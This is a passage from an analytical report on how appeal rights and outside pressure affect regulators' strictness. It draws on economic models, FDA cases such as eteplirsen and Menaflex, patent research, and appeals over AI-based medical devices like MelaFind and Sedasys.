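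The value of k is probably small for the FDA's internal appeals, because companies bring few of them and most fail. If k were 0.05, the threshold would rise only to 10.5%.

### Complaints from one side

The cost k applies only to refusals because a company that has won approval has nothing to appeal. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models how officials behave when only one side complains. In the model, an official has imperfect evidence about whether an applicant should receive a benefit. The applicant knows the truth but wants the benefit either way, so complains only when wrongly denied it. Supervisors investigate complaints, check other decisions less often, and penalise the official for any mistake they find.

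Suppose an official is 80% sure that a product should stay off the market. If the official refuses it, there is a 20% chance that the refusal is wrong, in which case the company complains and a supervisor finds the mistake. If the official approves it, there is an 80% chance that the approval is wrong, but nobody complains. If supervisors check one approval in ten, there is only an 8% chance that they will find a mistake. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore approve the product despite believing it is unsafe. To remove this temptation, supervisors would have to check at least a quarter of approvals.

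Prendergast points to the Los Angeles police, who began taking complaints against officers much more seriously in 1998. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. Officers can reduce complaints from suspects by making fewer arrests, though other things may have contributed to the fall.

Officials may give in even without a formal penalty. In the model in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009), regulators want to make good decisions but also care about their reputations. A company threatens to publicise any mistake that goes against it, but keeps quiet about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators don't mind, because the publicity shows how good their judgement is. Less able ones sometimes give the company what it wants, even when their evidence points the other way, because nobody will find out if they were wrong. They do this only if they care enough about their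 reputations.

In a 2007 version of the paper, Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate US electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms, who presumably worried less about their next job, were more likely to review a company's prices when its costs were falling. An extra year of term length was associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. Leaver acknowledges that commissioners may also have learned on the job, which would produce a similar pattern.

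Leaver's weaker regulators become too tough instead if critics publicise only the mistakes that favour companies. The bias disappears if both kinds of mistake come to light. Drug regulators may already face the first situation, because a drug's side effects are easier to see than the benefits lost through a refusal. If so, a right of appeal would draw attention to wrongful refusals, which the public overlooks, and could make the regulator more balanced. Prendergast likewise thinks the one-sided model fits best where the people harmed by a mistake don't know about it or aren't organised enough to complain.

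A right of appeal affects applicants unequally because some can't afford to use it. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) shows that a judge with no personal bias can come to favour richer litigants if the judge has a strong enough dislike of being overruled. A regulator might likewise apply a looser threshold of 15% to a large company that is sure to appeal and a stricter one of 10% to a small company that can't afford to.

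*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) gives a more optimistic account. It assumes that the appeal court always reaches the right decision, and that the first decision-maker and the parties all know what that decision would be. A decision-maker who wants to be too harsh therefore moves close enough to the right answer that an appeal isn't worth its cost. If only one side can appeal, decisions that wrongly favour that side go uncorrected, but the right of appeal doesn't cause them. An official can refuse an unsafe product without risking an appeal, because the company knows it would lose.

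So one-sided appeals do the most damage when officials are unsure of themselves or don't trust the reviewer, because those officials may approve a product they would rightly have refused, just to avoid the argument. Shavell also shows, in an extension of his model, that decision-makers who can't predict an appeal will aim for what they expect the court to decide on average. If the reviewer is more lenient than the regulator, the regulator's first decisions will tend to become more lenient too.

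### What correcting errors is worth

The usual argument for appeals is that they correct mistakes. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that they do so cheaply, because the losing side often knows when a decision was wrong. A second tribunal can concentrate on the cases losers bring, which may cost less than improving every first decision.

Suppose a regulator refuses 100 products, 20 of them wrongly, and all 100 companies appeal. The reviewer reverses half of the wrongful refusals, which puts ten safe products on the market. It also reverses 10% of the 80 rightful refusals, which lets through eight unsafe ones. If each safe product brings a benefit of B = 1 and each unsafe one does harm of H = 9, the gain is 10 and the loss is 72. The appeals raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to 82 but leave society worse off by 62.

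The appeals would do net good only if the reviewer reversed fewer than about 1.4% of the rightful refusals, or roughly one of the 80. If the two errors are equally harmful, so that B = H = 1, the same reviewer produces a gain of 10 and a loss of 8. The appeals are then worth having if they are cheap to run, as long as the reviewer reverses fewer than 12.5% of the rightful refusals.

The results differ because eight of the 18 products the reviewer approves (44%) are unsafe. That share is acceptable if the errors are equally harmful, since the threshold is then 50%, but far too high if the threshold is 10%. A reviewer who judged the evidence accurately and applied the regulator's threshold would not approve such a risky group. Appeals are therefore dangerous when the reviewer is more lenient than the regulator or worse at judging the evidence.

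The example also assumes that every refused company appeals. Shavell expects companies with bad cases not to appeal, which would greatly reduce the loss. If only 11 of the 80 rightly refused companies appealed, and the reviewer still reversed 10% of their refusals, the loss would be 9.9, just below the gain.

A note in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) explains that appeals separate good cases from bad ones only if an appeal costs more than it is worth to someone with a bad case and less than it is worth to someone with a good one. Drugs will often fail this test. If approval is worth $200 million, a 10% chance of winning is worth $20 million, far more than an appeal costs. Shavell's solution is to charge a fee. If the appeal itself cost $1 million, a fee between $19 million and $99 million would deter companies with a 10% chance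 of winning but not those with a 50% chance.

Few small drug companies could pay such a fee. The fee would also screen drugs by their commercial value as much as by their merits, since a company with a drug worth $2 billion would pay it even for a 10% chance of approval. A company also may not know whether the regulator was wrong to refuse its drug. Outlook and the FDA's reviewers disagreed about the same trials, and both sides may have been sincere.

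Edward Schwartz objected to Shavell's assumption that judges infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge could reverse every appealed decision, but then everyone would start appealing. Shavell replied in defense of the assumption, and reported that law teachers would think it unseemly for a judge to give the appeal itself as a reason.

It may also be sensible to limit appeals by their chance of success. Shavell (2010) argues in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that there should be no appeal where the initial chance is very low, and that where it is moderate, the court should first decide whether to hear the case. By that standard, an automatic second appeal within the FDA's drug centre is hard to justify, because a further appeal there has hardly ever fully overturned the decision below. However, the possibility of a second appeal might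 make the first reviewer more careful.

### Why a regulator might become stricter

Officials who know that a reviewer will correct their mistakes may worry less about making them. If appeals correct half of all wrongful refusals, the expected loss from a wrongful refusal falls from B to B/2, and the regulator can refuse more freely. Hübert similarly finds that the possibility of an appeal lets judges put less effort into reaching the right decision.

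Officials may also fear legal challenges to their approvals. If approval carries an expected litigation cost of j, the threshold becomes (B + k − j)/(B + H). The table shows the effect of these changes when B = 1 and H = 9, leaving out any unsafe products that the reviewer lets through.

| What officials expect | Highest risk they will approve |
|---|---:|
| No appeals or lawsuits | 10.0% |
| Refusing carries a cost of 0.5 | 15.0% |
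| Appeals correct half of wrongful refusals, at no cost to officials | 5.3% |
| Appeals correct half of wrongful refusals, and refusing carries a cost of 0.5 | 10.5% |
| Approving carries a cost of 0.5 | 5.0% |
| Approving and refusing each carry a cost of 0.5 | 10.0% |

When an appeal both corrects errors and causes officials trouble, the two effects nearly cancel out. With these figures, the regulator becomes more lenient only if k is above 0.45. In practice, knowing that an appeal can correct their mistakes probably reassures officials less than the table suggests. A successful appeal doesn't give patients back the time they spent waiting, and being overruled doesn't reassure officials who care mainly about their own record.

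US drug law makes it hard for outsiders to challenge an approval, so j comes mostly from bad publicity and angry legislators. If outsiders could sue as easily as companies can appeal, the pressures to approve and to refuse might balance, as in the last row. But officials would then face trouble whatever they decided, and would have more reason to delay.

A regulator can avoid an appeal by asking for more data instead of refusing. Suppose a product has a 12% chance of being unsafe, and the regulator's expected loss is 1.08 if it approves, 0.88 if it refuses, and 0.9 if it waits for another trial that would settle the question. Without a right of appeal, refusing is slightly better than waiting. If the possibility of an appeal adds 0.5 to the loss from refusing, waiting becomes the best choice. The company that the right was supposed to help then gets a request for another trial instead of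 a decision it can contest. The FDA's appeal procedure makes this possible because it covers refusals but not advice about what trials to run.

Prendergast reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how supervisors can keep officials willing to refuse. Supervisors can give officials more time to become sure of their decisions, ignore some justified complaints, and check more of the decisions that nobody has complained about. These policies make it safer for officials to refuse, so applicants are denied more often than they would be if supervisors did not have to worry about officials giving in. This is another possible reason why the FDA grants so few appeals. Senior officials may back their reviewers partly to keep them willing to refuse.

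An appeal right can also change which products companies submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and decides whether to test it further, submit it or abandon it. When applying is expensive, companies with weak products are less likely to apply, so the regulator trusts applications more and approves them more often. Wrongful refusals then become less common and wrongful approvals more common.

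Carpenter and Ting do not model appeals, but the same reasoning suggests that a generous appeal right would make applications less credible. Suppose an application costs $10 million and approval would be worth $150 million. A company with a 5% chance of approval won't apply, because that chance is worth only $7.5 million. If a cheap appeal raises its overall chance to 8%, applying is worth $12 million, so the company applies. The regulator then sees more weak products and refuses more of them, even if its threshold stays the same. If refusals rose after an appeal right was introduced, that would not prove the regulator had become stricter.

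### The assumptions that decide the result

A right of appeal's effect on first decisions depends most on what officials stand to lose. If an agency treats appeals as routine and officials' careers don't suffer, k is close to zero. The prospect of correction then matters more, and the right of appeal should make the regulator stricter. If companies can damage an official's career or the agency's budget, k could be large and the regulator could become more lenient.

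The same k also has less effect when errors are more serious. A k of 0.5 raises the threshold by five percentage points when B = 1 and H = 9, but by 25 points, from 50% to 75%, when B = H = 1. This holds only if officials take harm to the public as seriously as trouble to themselves. If they don't, they may approve even a very dangerous product because its maker is persistent.

Whether the appeals themselves do more good than harm depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrongful refusals from rightful ones. If every refused company appeals, the reviewer's chance of reversing a wrongful refusal, divided by its chance of reversing a rightful one, must exceed the number of rightful refusals per wrongful one multiplied by H/B. With 80 rightful and 20 wrongful refusals and H/B = 9, the reviewer must be more than 36 times as likely to reverse a wrongful refusal as a rightful one. If the two errors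 are equally harmful (H/B = 1), the ratio must exceed only four, and the reviewer in the example has a ratio of five. The required ratio is lower when the regulator is less accurate. If half of its refusals were wrongful, the ratio required at H/B = 9 would fall from 36 to nine.

Few of these quantities can be observed. Carpenter and Ting tested their theory only on wrongful approvals, partly because it is almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere have wrongly refused. Nor can we tell from the share of appeals that succeed whether appeals do more good than harm. The reviewer in the example grants 18 of 100 appeals and does great harm when H/B = 9. A reviewer who reversed 90% of the wrongful refusals and none of the rightful ones would also grant 18, for a gain of 18 and no loss.

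## Have appeals and pressure made regulators less strict?

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of appeals on how much evidence a drug regulator demands. Researchers would need to compare similar applications with and without a right of appeal, but every company that applies to the FDA has the same right. In theory, the prospect of an appeal can push officials towards either approval or refusal. The closest evidence comes from a few well-documented disputes and from research on patents.

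Companies in these disputes rarely relied on the formal procedure alone. A formal appeal goes to a particular official, who works from a fixed file and gives written reasons. Lobbying and publicity can reach any official at any time, including before the first decision, and officials don't have to answer them in writing. So even if a regulator gives way to lobbying, that doesn't show that appeals make it lenient. A good appeal procedure might even relieve some of the pressure by giving an aggrieved company another way to contest the decision.

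### Eteplirsen and the staff appeal against approval

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and usually die before they are 40. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of them make a shortened form of the protein. The drug's main study had only 12 boys, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks.

The FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended refusing to approve eteplirsen. In April 2016 an advisory panel voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a laboratory marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives, according to Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016).

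Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, had leaned towards approval since 2014. She took reviewers to between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, often including boys with the disease. One reviewer called these meetings "intimidating". In May 2016, before the reviewers had finished drafting their reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug. She then asked Sarepta for early results from another trial and told the company to expect approval within four working days if the increase in dystrophin was meaningful.

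After 48 weeks of treatment, dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the rise was calculated. Woodcock thought even a small increase was reasonably likely to help. BioPharma Dive reported that Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level.

In July Unger appealed against the approval, using an FDA procedure for scientific disputes among its own staff. The board that heard the appeal could check only whether Woodcock had considered the evidence and given Unger a proper chance to object. It found that she had done both, though it feared that her early involvement had "chilled scientific debate". The board noted that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific argument, and it urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts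 to do so. Borio added her own view that the evidence did not justify approval.

Califf upheld the centre director's decision to approve eteplirsen. He wrote that overruling a centre director would be right only if the decision "could not be supported by the available data and information". He also did not want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*. The FDA approved the drug that September.

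Unger's appeal received a much weaker review than a refused company's appeal does. When Outlook appealed, a senior official reweighed the trial evidence. Unger's appeal led to a check on procedure, and then the commissioner deferred to the official Unger was challenging. An agency can therefore allow appeals against both refusals and approvals and still favour applicants.

It is harder to say whether pressure changed Woodcock's mind. The FDA received many letters from the public and Congress, some abusive, and Unger and another reviewer thought she was preoccupied with outside pressure. She also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without an approval it would run out of money to study this and similar drugs. But she had long believed her reviewers were too cautious about accelerated approval, and she told the panel that regulators think too little about the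 harm of rejecting a drug that works. Califf asked her about Sarepta's finances and concluded that she had based her decision on the science.

The pressure may have mattered most at the start. Woodcock said she became involved partly because of the public excitement over a 2013 article about the first study. She and Unger later agreed that the article's findings were misleading.

### What followed the approval

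Unger had warned that approving eteplirsen would lower the standard for later drugs. Califf thought the case was unusual enough to limit its influence, and Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* discussed both possibilities.

The FDA refused Sarepta's next Duchenne drug, golodirsen, in 2019, and Sarepta won a formal appeal. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Unger objected to approving another drug on the same unproven marker, especially one that raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. Peter Stein of the Office of New Drugs granted the appeal, though he criticised Sarepta for being slow to run the trial meant to confirm that eteplirsen works. The eteplirsen approval had probably made it harder to refuse golodirsen on the grounds that the marker was unproven. The appeal therefore extended the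 leniency the FDA had already shown with eteplirsen.

Later results have not shown clearly who was right about eteplirsen. In a trial of 79 boys, dystrophin was still below 1% of normal after 96 weeks, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. The boys' walking and breathing declined more slowly than those of untreated boys in other studies. But researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the drug.

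*Dystrophin Cardiomyopathies* describes a 2018 analysis that combined five randomised trials of eteplirsen and a rival drug, drisapersen, and found no significant overall benefit. But most of the 322 patients were in drisapersen trials, so the analysis provides little evidence about eteplirsen.

European regulators rejected eteplirsen. *30 Years Since the Proposal of Exon Skipping Therapy* reports that viltolarsen, a similar drug with conditional approval, did no better than a placebo in its confirmatory trial. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial covering golodirsen had missed its main goal. These results make it harder to argue that a tiny increase in dystrophin is a reliable sign of benefit, though they don't prove that eteplirsen is ineffective.

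### The knee implant that the FDA tried to take back

ReGen Biologics developed a collagen mesh, later called Menaflex, to repair the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. The company first sought full approval, then switched to clearance, which often takes much less evidence. A company can get clearance by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

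| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2006 | The FDA refuses ReGen's first application |
| November 2006 | ReGen loses a formal appeal, but the FDA invites a new application for a revised use |
| August 2007 | The FDA refuses the second application |
| December 2007 | Members of Congress start calling the FDA to complain |
| January 2008 | ReGen meets the FDA commissioner |
| July 2008 | ReGen submits a third application |
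| November 2008 | An advisory panel supports the device |
| December 2008 | The FDA clears it |
| September 2009 | An FDA inquiry calls for the decision to be re-evaluated |
| March 2011 | The FDA rescinds the clearance |
| September 2014 | The D.C. Circuit rules that the FDA used the wrong procedure |

ReGen's formal appeal in 2006 left the refusal in place but gave the company a way to try again. After the second refusal, ReGen did not appeal again. It spent months negotiating over special procedures while its political consultant pressed FDA officials and New Jersey lawmakers took up its case. FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009) reports that the head of the agency's legislative office told investigators the pressure from Congress was the most extreme he had seen.

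The pressure clearly changed how the FDA handled the third application. The commissioner had the agency convene a panel in about half the usual time. ReGen accused the reviewers of bias, and the head of the device centre barred them from speaking at the panel meeting, though nobody had investigated the accusation. Other officials replaced the lead reviewer's questions for the panel. The reviewers recommended refusal before and after the meeting, and so did a separate group of FDA scientists.

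The FDA also cleared the device for more patients than ReGen had applied for. The third application covered only long-standing injuries, but the clearance covered recent ones too. ReGen's own consultants had not disputed that the data showed no benefit for recent injuries.

The pressure may also have changed the outcome, but this is less certain. One person recalled that the commissioner had advised following the panel because "this is going to blow up". The head of the device centre denied any coercion and said the panel had persuaded him. His deputy for device reviews, who had opposed clearance in September and supported it in December, thought the commissioner wanted ReGen to win. The investigators could not determine how much this mattered, partly because neither official had explained in writing why the reviewers were wrong.

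ReGen also had a point. The FDA's lawyers advised in 2008 that the agency could not demand proof of clinical benefit for this kind of clearance, and that reviewers should compare the mesh with similar devices, not with ordinary knee surgery. What looks like a lower standard may therefore have been partly what the law required. A second formal appeal could have settled the legal question without involving the commissioner.

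The FDA investigators recommended that the agency use its existing appeal procedure and set up a properly staffed office to handle disputes that reach the commissioner. An attachment to their report called the FDA's willingness to consider alternatives to the usual appeal "particularly misguided". Officials had departed from the rules to avoid being accused of treating ReGen unfairly, and were then accused of favouring it.

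The FDA also faced pressure from the other side. In March 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the lobbying, and a senator complained to the FDA the same day. A new review team then found that the mesh was not equivalent to the older devices. A second panel generally considered it safe but had some doubts that it worked. The FDA rescinded the clearance, and ReGen sued but went bankrupt while the case was pending.

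Its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, took over the case and won on appeal by two votes to one. Kavanaugh (2014), in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell*, held that the FDA had to use the procedure Congress had given it for reclassifying devices, with public notice and comment, and could not avoid it by claiming an inherent power to correct mistakes. The FDA argued that political pressure had tainted the original decision. Kavanaugh replied that lawmakers had lobbied on both sides and that speaking up for constituents was a proper part of their job. In dissent, Judge Pillard wrote that there was "no evidence" that the device had any beneficial effect for its intended use.

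A surgeon in Denver implanted the device in November 2015, according to Orthopedics This Week's *Collagen Meniscus Implant Reaches U.S. Patients* (2015). About a year and a half later, the FDA (2017) cleared a larger version. The company compared it with the mesh cleared in 2008 and did not need to provide a clinical evaluation. When a regulator judges each new product against older ones, one doubtful clearance can lower the standard for all the products that rely on it, a problem the 2009 inquiry had warned about.

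### What patents add

The patent system comes closer to a test of one-sided appeals. When the US Patent and Trademark Office refuses a patent, the applicant can eventually appeal to the Federal Circuit, a specialist court. Applicants don't appeal when they win, so the court mostly reviews refusals.

The legal scholar Jonathan Masur argues that this leads the patent office to grant doubtful patents to avoid appeals (summarised in Ouellette, 2011). He argues that it also makes the law more generous over time, because the court tends to leave the law unchanged when it upholds a refusal and to widen it when it overturns one. *The PTO’s Asymmetric Incentives* (Wasserman, 2011) makes a related argument that the office's lopsided incentives put pressure on patent law to expand.

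Ouellette thinks Masur's model is too simple and understates the role of the Supreme Court, which also changes the limits of what people can patent. The history of software and gene patents partly supports the model. The patent office refused patents on inventions that were borderline under existing law, and the Federal Circuit overturned the refusals and expanded what could be patented. But an office determined to avoid appeals would have granted those patents in the first place.

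The best-known statistical tests examine other incentives. Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, studied fees that the patent office collects only if it grants a patent. They compared grant rates and found that the office favoured applications that would bring in more money. These included applications for technologies whose owners tend to keep paying renewal fees, and applications from large companies, which don't get the discounts that small ones do.

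Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, studied whether repeat filings lead the office to grant more patents. A refused applicant can file again, so the office can be sure it has finished with an application only when it grants the patent. They found that the office granted patents most readily when it was short of resources, especially in fields where applicants often refile, which is what we would expect if repeat filings made it less strict.

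Neither test measured how much a right to appeal changes grant rates. The work on refiling may still be more useful for drug regulation, because refused drug companies resubmit far more often than they appeal. It suggests that an agency can become more lenient just because applicants keep refiling.

But an effect found in patents could easily be smaller in drugs, or even reversed, because the two differ in important ways. Refiling a patent application is cheap, while a drug company may have to pay for another trial. A patent examiner spends hours on an application, while FDA reviewers spend months. Competitors can challenge a bad patent later, but outsiders can rarely challenge a drug approval. The FDA charges its application fee whether or not it approves the drug. Perhaps most important, a bad patent rarely causes deaths, so patent examiners have less reason to fear a wrongful approval.

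### The reversals of 2026

The FDA reversed several prominent refusals in 2026, but among the best-documented cases, only the reversal on Outlook's Lytenava resulted from a formal appeal. New background data came before the appeal, but they did not change the FDA's decision until a more senior official considered them.

The FDA reversed its refusal to approve Replimune's melanoma treatment, Tudriqev, after public protest and a change of FDA leadership, followed by a panel meeting. The larger trial was still running, so its results could not have caused the reversal. It is impossible to separate the effects of the protest, the new officials and the panel's vote.

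Moderna's case moved much faster. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review its flu vaccine because the main trial had compared it with a standard-dose vaccine, although US health authorities recommend stronger ones for people aged 65 and over. Moderna made the refusal public and said the agency had earlier accepted the trial's design. About a week later, after meeting the company, the FDA agreed to review the vaccine. Moderna had divided its application by age group and offered to run a further study in older people, but it had not produced new trial results or won a formal appeal.

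In Moderna's case, the FDA changed its position after publicity, but the company also made a concession. It promised to provide the evidence the FDA wanted, though later than the agency had asked for. The FDA thus loosened its requirement for putting a vaccine on the market but did not drop it.

These reversals don't necessarily mean that the FDA is less strict than it used to be. Replimune and Moderna complained that the agency had asked for more than its staff had led them to expect. If they were right, the reversals partly restored the old standard. The cases are also a biased sample, because a dramatic reversal attracts more attention than a refusal that stands. Capricor had a public panel meeting in the same week as Replimune, and the FDA again refused to approve its treatment.

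### The evidence on the other side

The FDA's drug centre granted only 16% of formal appeals from 2003 to 2014, which suggests that its reviewers had little reason to fear being overruled. But the rate would also be low if reviewers had already approved every borderline drug to avoid a dispute, so that only the weakest cases were appealed.

Companies' behaviour after a refusal is better evidence. Outlook ran another trial after its first refusal, and few companies would pay for that if they could win approval by complaining. The FDA has also refused companies with larger trials than Sarepta's. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, it rejected an earlier Duchenne drug that had gone through three randomised trials with 290 patients, because the benefit was not clear. Daval and colleagues found that the agency asked for two cancer uses of the drug atezolizumab to be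 withdrawn even though its advisers had voted to keep them.

Pressure can also make a regulator stricter, as when the health secretary overruled the FDA's scientists on emergency contraception. The press and Congress helped push the FDA into rescinding its clearance of Menaflex.

Some refusals are also mistakes, and correcting one doesn't lower the standard. In the dispute over missing data that Torrente and Kaur describe, the company won approval because the analysis improved, so the approval wasn't a sign of leniency.

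### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is much better on individual decisions than on a regulator's general strictness.

| Claim | Strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure can change how a regulator handles an application | Strong | FDA investigators documented this for Menaflex |
| Pressure can turn a likely refusal into an approval | Moderate | Officials in the main cases also had scientific or legal reasons |
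| One lenient decision can help later products | Moderate for drugs, strong for devices cleared by comparison | Golodirsen followed eteplirsen, and the larger knee implant relied on the first |
| Formal appeals make regulators less strict overall | Weak | The patent tests measure other incentives, and few drug appeals succeed |
| Formal appeals make regulators stricter overall | Very weak | The argument is almost entirely theoretical |

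FDA meeting records may allow a more direct test of the effect of appeals than any of the cases above. Between 2015 and 2017 the FDA stopped accepting appeals against its reviewers' advice on trials, while companies could still appeal against refusals. Researchers with access to the records could check whether reviewers then began asking for larger or additional trials. If reviewers did, the right of appeal had probably been holding them back. Other changes in drug law during those years would complicate the comparison.

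## What recourse exists where AI systems already need approval?

Some AI systems already need official permission, mostly because they are part of a product that governments regulated long before AI, such as a medical device or a car. Their makers have the same appeal rights as anyone else who sells that kind of product. Medical devices have the longest record. Around 2010 the FDA turned down two computerised devices, a skin scanner called MelaFind and a sedation machine called Sedasys. The FDA approved both after their makers contested the refusals, and neither is still on sale.

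### MelaFind and the binding agreement

MelaFind was a handheld scanner that helped dermatologists decide whether to remove a suspicious mole. It photographed the mole at ten wavelengths of light, and software rated how disorganised the mole's structure was and gave a positive or negative result. The FDA (2022) later described the software as based on AI and machine learning.

Before running its main trial, MELA Sciences, the maker of MelaFind, signed a binding agreement with the FDA on the trial's design and how it would measure accuracy. The trial covered 1,831 moles from 1,383 patients. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011), MelaFind flagged 112 of the 114 melanomas in the main analysis, or 98.3%. The company had to show with 95% confidence that the true figure was at least 95%. Its one-sided method put the lower limit at 95.1%, just enough to pass, but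 a two-sided interval would have put it at 94.1%.

MelaFind was much worse at recognising harmless moles. It cleared 10.6% of them, compared with 5.5% for the trial's dermatologists. And since the dermatologists had already decided to remove every mole in the trial, the results couldn't show whether MelaFind would catch melanomas that a doctor would have left alone. The device also failed to read some moles, and these were more likely to be dangerous than the ones it flagged:

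| MelaFind result | Moles | Melanomas or other high-grade moles | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 1,479 | 173 | 11.7% |
| Negative | 160 | 3 | 1.9% |
| No reading | 155 | 29 | 18.7% |

In a second study, 110 dermatologists looked at photographs of moles from the trial. On average they missed 28% of the melanomas, while MelaFind missed 3%. But they cleared 51% of the harmless moles, compared with 9% for MelaFind. Four of the dermatologists caught about as many melanomas as MelaFind and cleared about 10% of the harmless moles. Much of MelaFind's advantage in catching melanomas therefore seems to have come from recommending the removal of nearly every mole.

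MELA applied for approval of its MelaFind device in June 2009. The FDA at first found the application not approvable and, citing problems with the data, would not send it to an advisory panel. It later relented (Newmyer, 2011, *Is the FDA killing innovation?*). Two days before the panel's vote in November 2010, the agency released a review in which its staff warned that the device might cause "more harm than good" and urged the company to run a new trial, according to MedCity News. The panel voted 10 to 6 that MelaFind was safe and 8 to 6 that it was effective, and split 8 to 7, with one abstention, on whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

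Several panellists worried about doctors who weren't skin specialists using the device. In response, MELA limited it to dermatologists in February 2011 and added a training programme in May. The company also filed a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA commissioner take action. MELA Sciences (2011) asked the commissioner to enforce the binding agreement, complained that it had waited nearly six months for a meeting, and noted that the FDA had 180 days to respond. Going public carried some risk. An investor who was a friend of MELA's chief executive, Joseph Gulfo, told Newmyer that he had warned Gulfo against "effectively committing career suicide" by criticising the agency.

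In July the head of the FDA's device centre, Jeff Shuren, acknowledged to Congress that the agency should have sent MelaFind to a panel from the start. The FDA approved the device on November 1, a few days before the 180 days ran out. The company credited the binding agreement, according to Medtech Insight's *Mela Sciences Cites Binding Study Protocol Pact As Key To FDA Reversal*. That is plausible, since MELA could hold the agency to much more specific terms than the e-cigarette companies, which had relied on vague guidance. But in its own summary the FDA gave most weight to the narrower use and the training, and the panel vote and the congressional hearing came in the same twelve months.

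MELA began selling the device in March 2012 (MELA Sciences, 2012). As a condition of approval, the company had to study whether MelaFind helped dermatologists find more melanomas without many more false alarms. That study ended in 2016 because the company had changed the device's software. The FDA accepted a study of doctors reading cases as support for the new version. The company, now called STRATA Skin Sciences, has since discontinued the MelaFind business, so experience in ordinary clinics never settled the disagreement between the panel and the FDA's staff.

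Later developers may have an easier time. In 2022 the FDA proposed moving devices like MelaFind into a lower risk class, partly because AI research had taught it more about how such software performs. A notice on the reclassification appeared in the Federal Register in March 2026, according to Innolitics, a firm that publishes a database of device decisions.

### Sedasys and the panel that never met

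Sedasys gave patients the sedative propofol during procedures such as colonoscopies. Its computer controlled the dose and monitored the patient's vital signs, so a doctor and nurses could sedate someone without an anaesthetist giving the drug. In the main trial of 1,000 patients, blood oxygen fell less with Sedasys than with the usual sedatives.

The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reported that an FDA panel backed Sedasys by 8 votes to 2 in May 2009, with conditions. One condition was that a team of three people be present whenever it was in use. The FDA still refused approval in February 2010, concluding that the evidence did not give a reasonable assurance of safety. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery made the device, said the FDA's letter described ways forward, including more clinical studies. By then the EU and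 Canada had approved Sedasys for colonoscopies, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*.

Ethicon chose to appeal. US device law entitles a company whose application the FDA has denied to a review by an independent advisory committee, a right that drug companies don't have. The Pink Sheet's *J&J Gets Second Chance At Sedasys Sedation Device Approval* called the process "rarely used". It was also slow:

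| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2010 | The FDA sends a "not approvable" letter |
| March 25, 2010 | Ethicon asks for a review and treats the letter as a denial |
| October 26, 2010 | The FDA issues a formal denial |
| November 5, 2010 | The FDA grants the review |
| November 21, 2011 | The FDA announces a panel meeting for December 14 |
| November 28, 2011 | Ethicon withdraws its appeal |
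| May 3, 2013 | The FDA approves Sedasys |

Most of these dates come from the FDA notice that cancelled the meeting, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). Ethicon waited seven months for a formal denial before the agency would grant the review, much as a drug company needs a formal order before it can go to court. Ethicon then waited another year for a review date.

Ethicon dropped the appeal because the FDA had agreed to review the application again, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. The timing, about two weeks before the hearing, suggests that the approaching hearing helped produce the deal. The FDA had already lost one panel vote on Sedasys by a wide margin and may not have wanted to risk another, while Ethicon avoided a public defeat. Eisai's dispute with the Australian regulator over lecanemab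 also ended in a settlement before the tribunal ruled.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. Many anaesthetists had opposed it. Given the poor sales, the three years of delay probably harmed patients less than the company's supporters had feared. But the sales don't show that the FDA was right to refuse the machine, since hospitals can decline to buy something safe.

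### How device appeals differ from drug appeals

A device company, like a drug company, usually starts by appealing to the supervisor of whoever made the decision. The two processes differ in what the company can appeal and what happens next.

A drug company can't formally appeal a request for more data or the FDA's advice about a trial. A device company can ask a supervisor to review a request for additional information or a letter listing major deficiencies, as Golden explains. For some trials, it can also appeal if it and the reviewers fail to agree on a protocol. These options make it harder for officials to avoid an appeal by asking for another study instead of refusing, though a company may hesitate to use them during a review for fear of annoying the reviewers.

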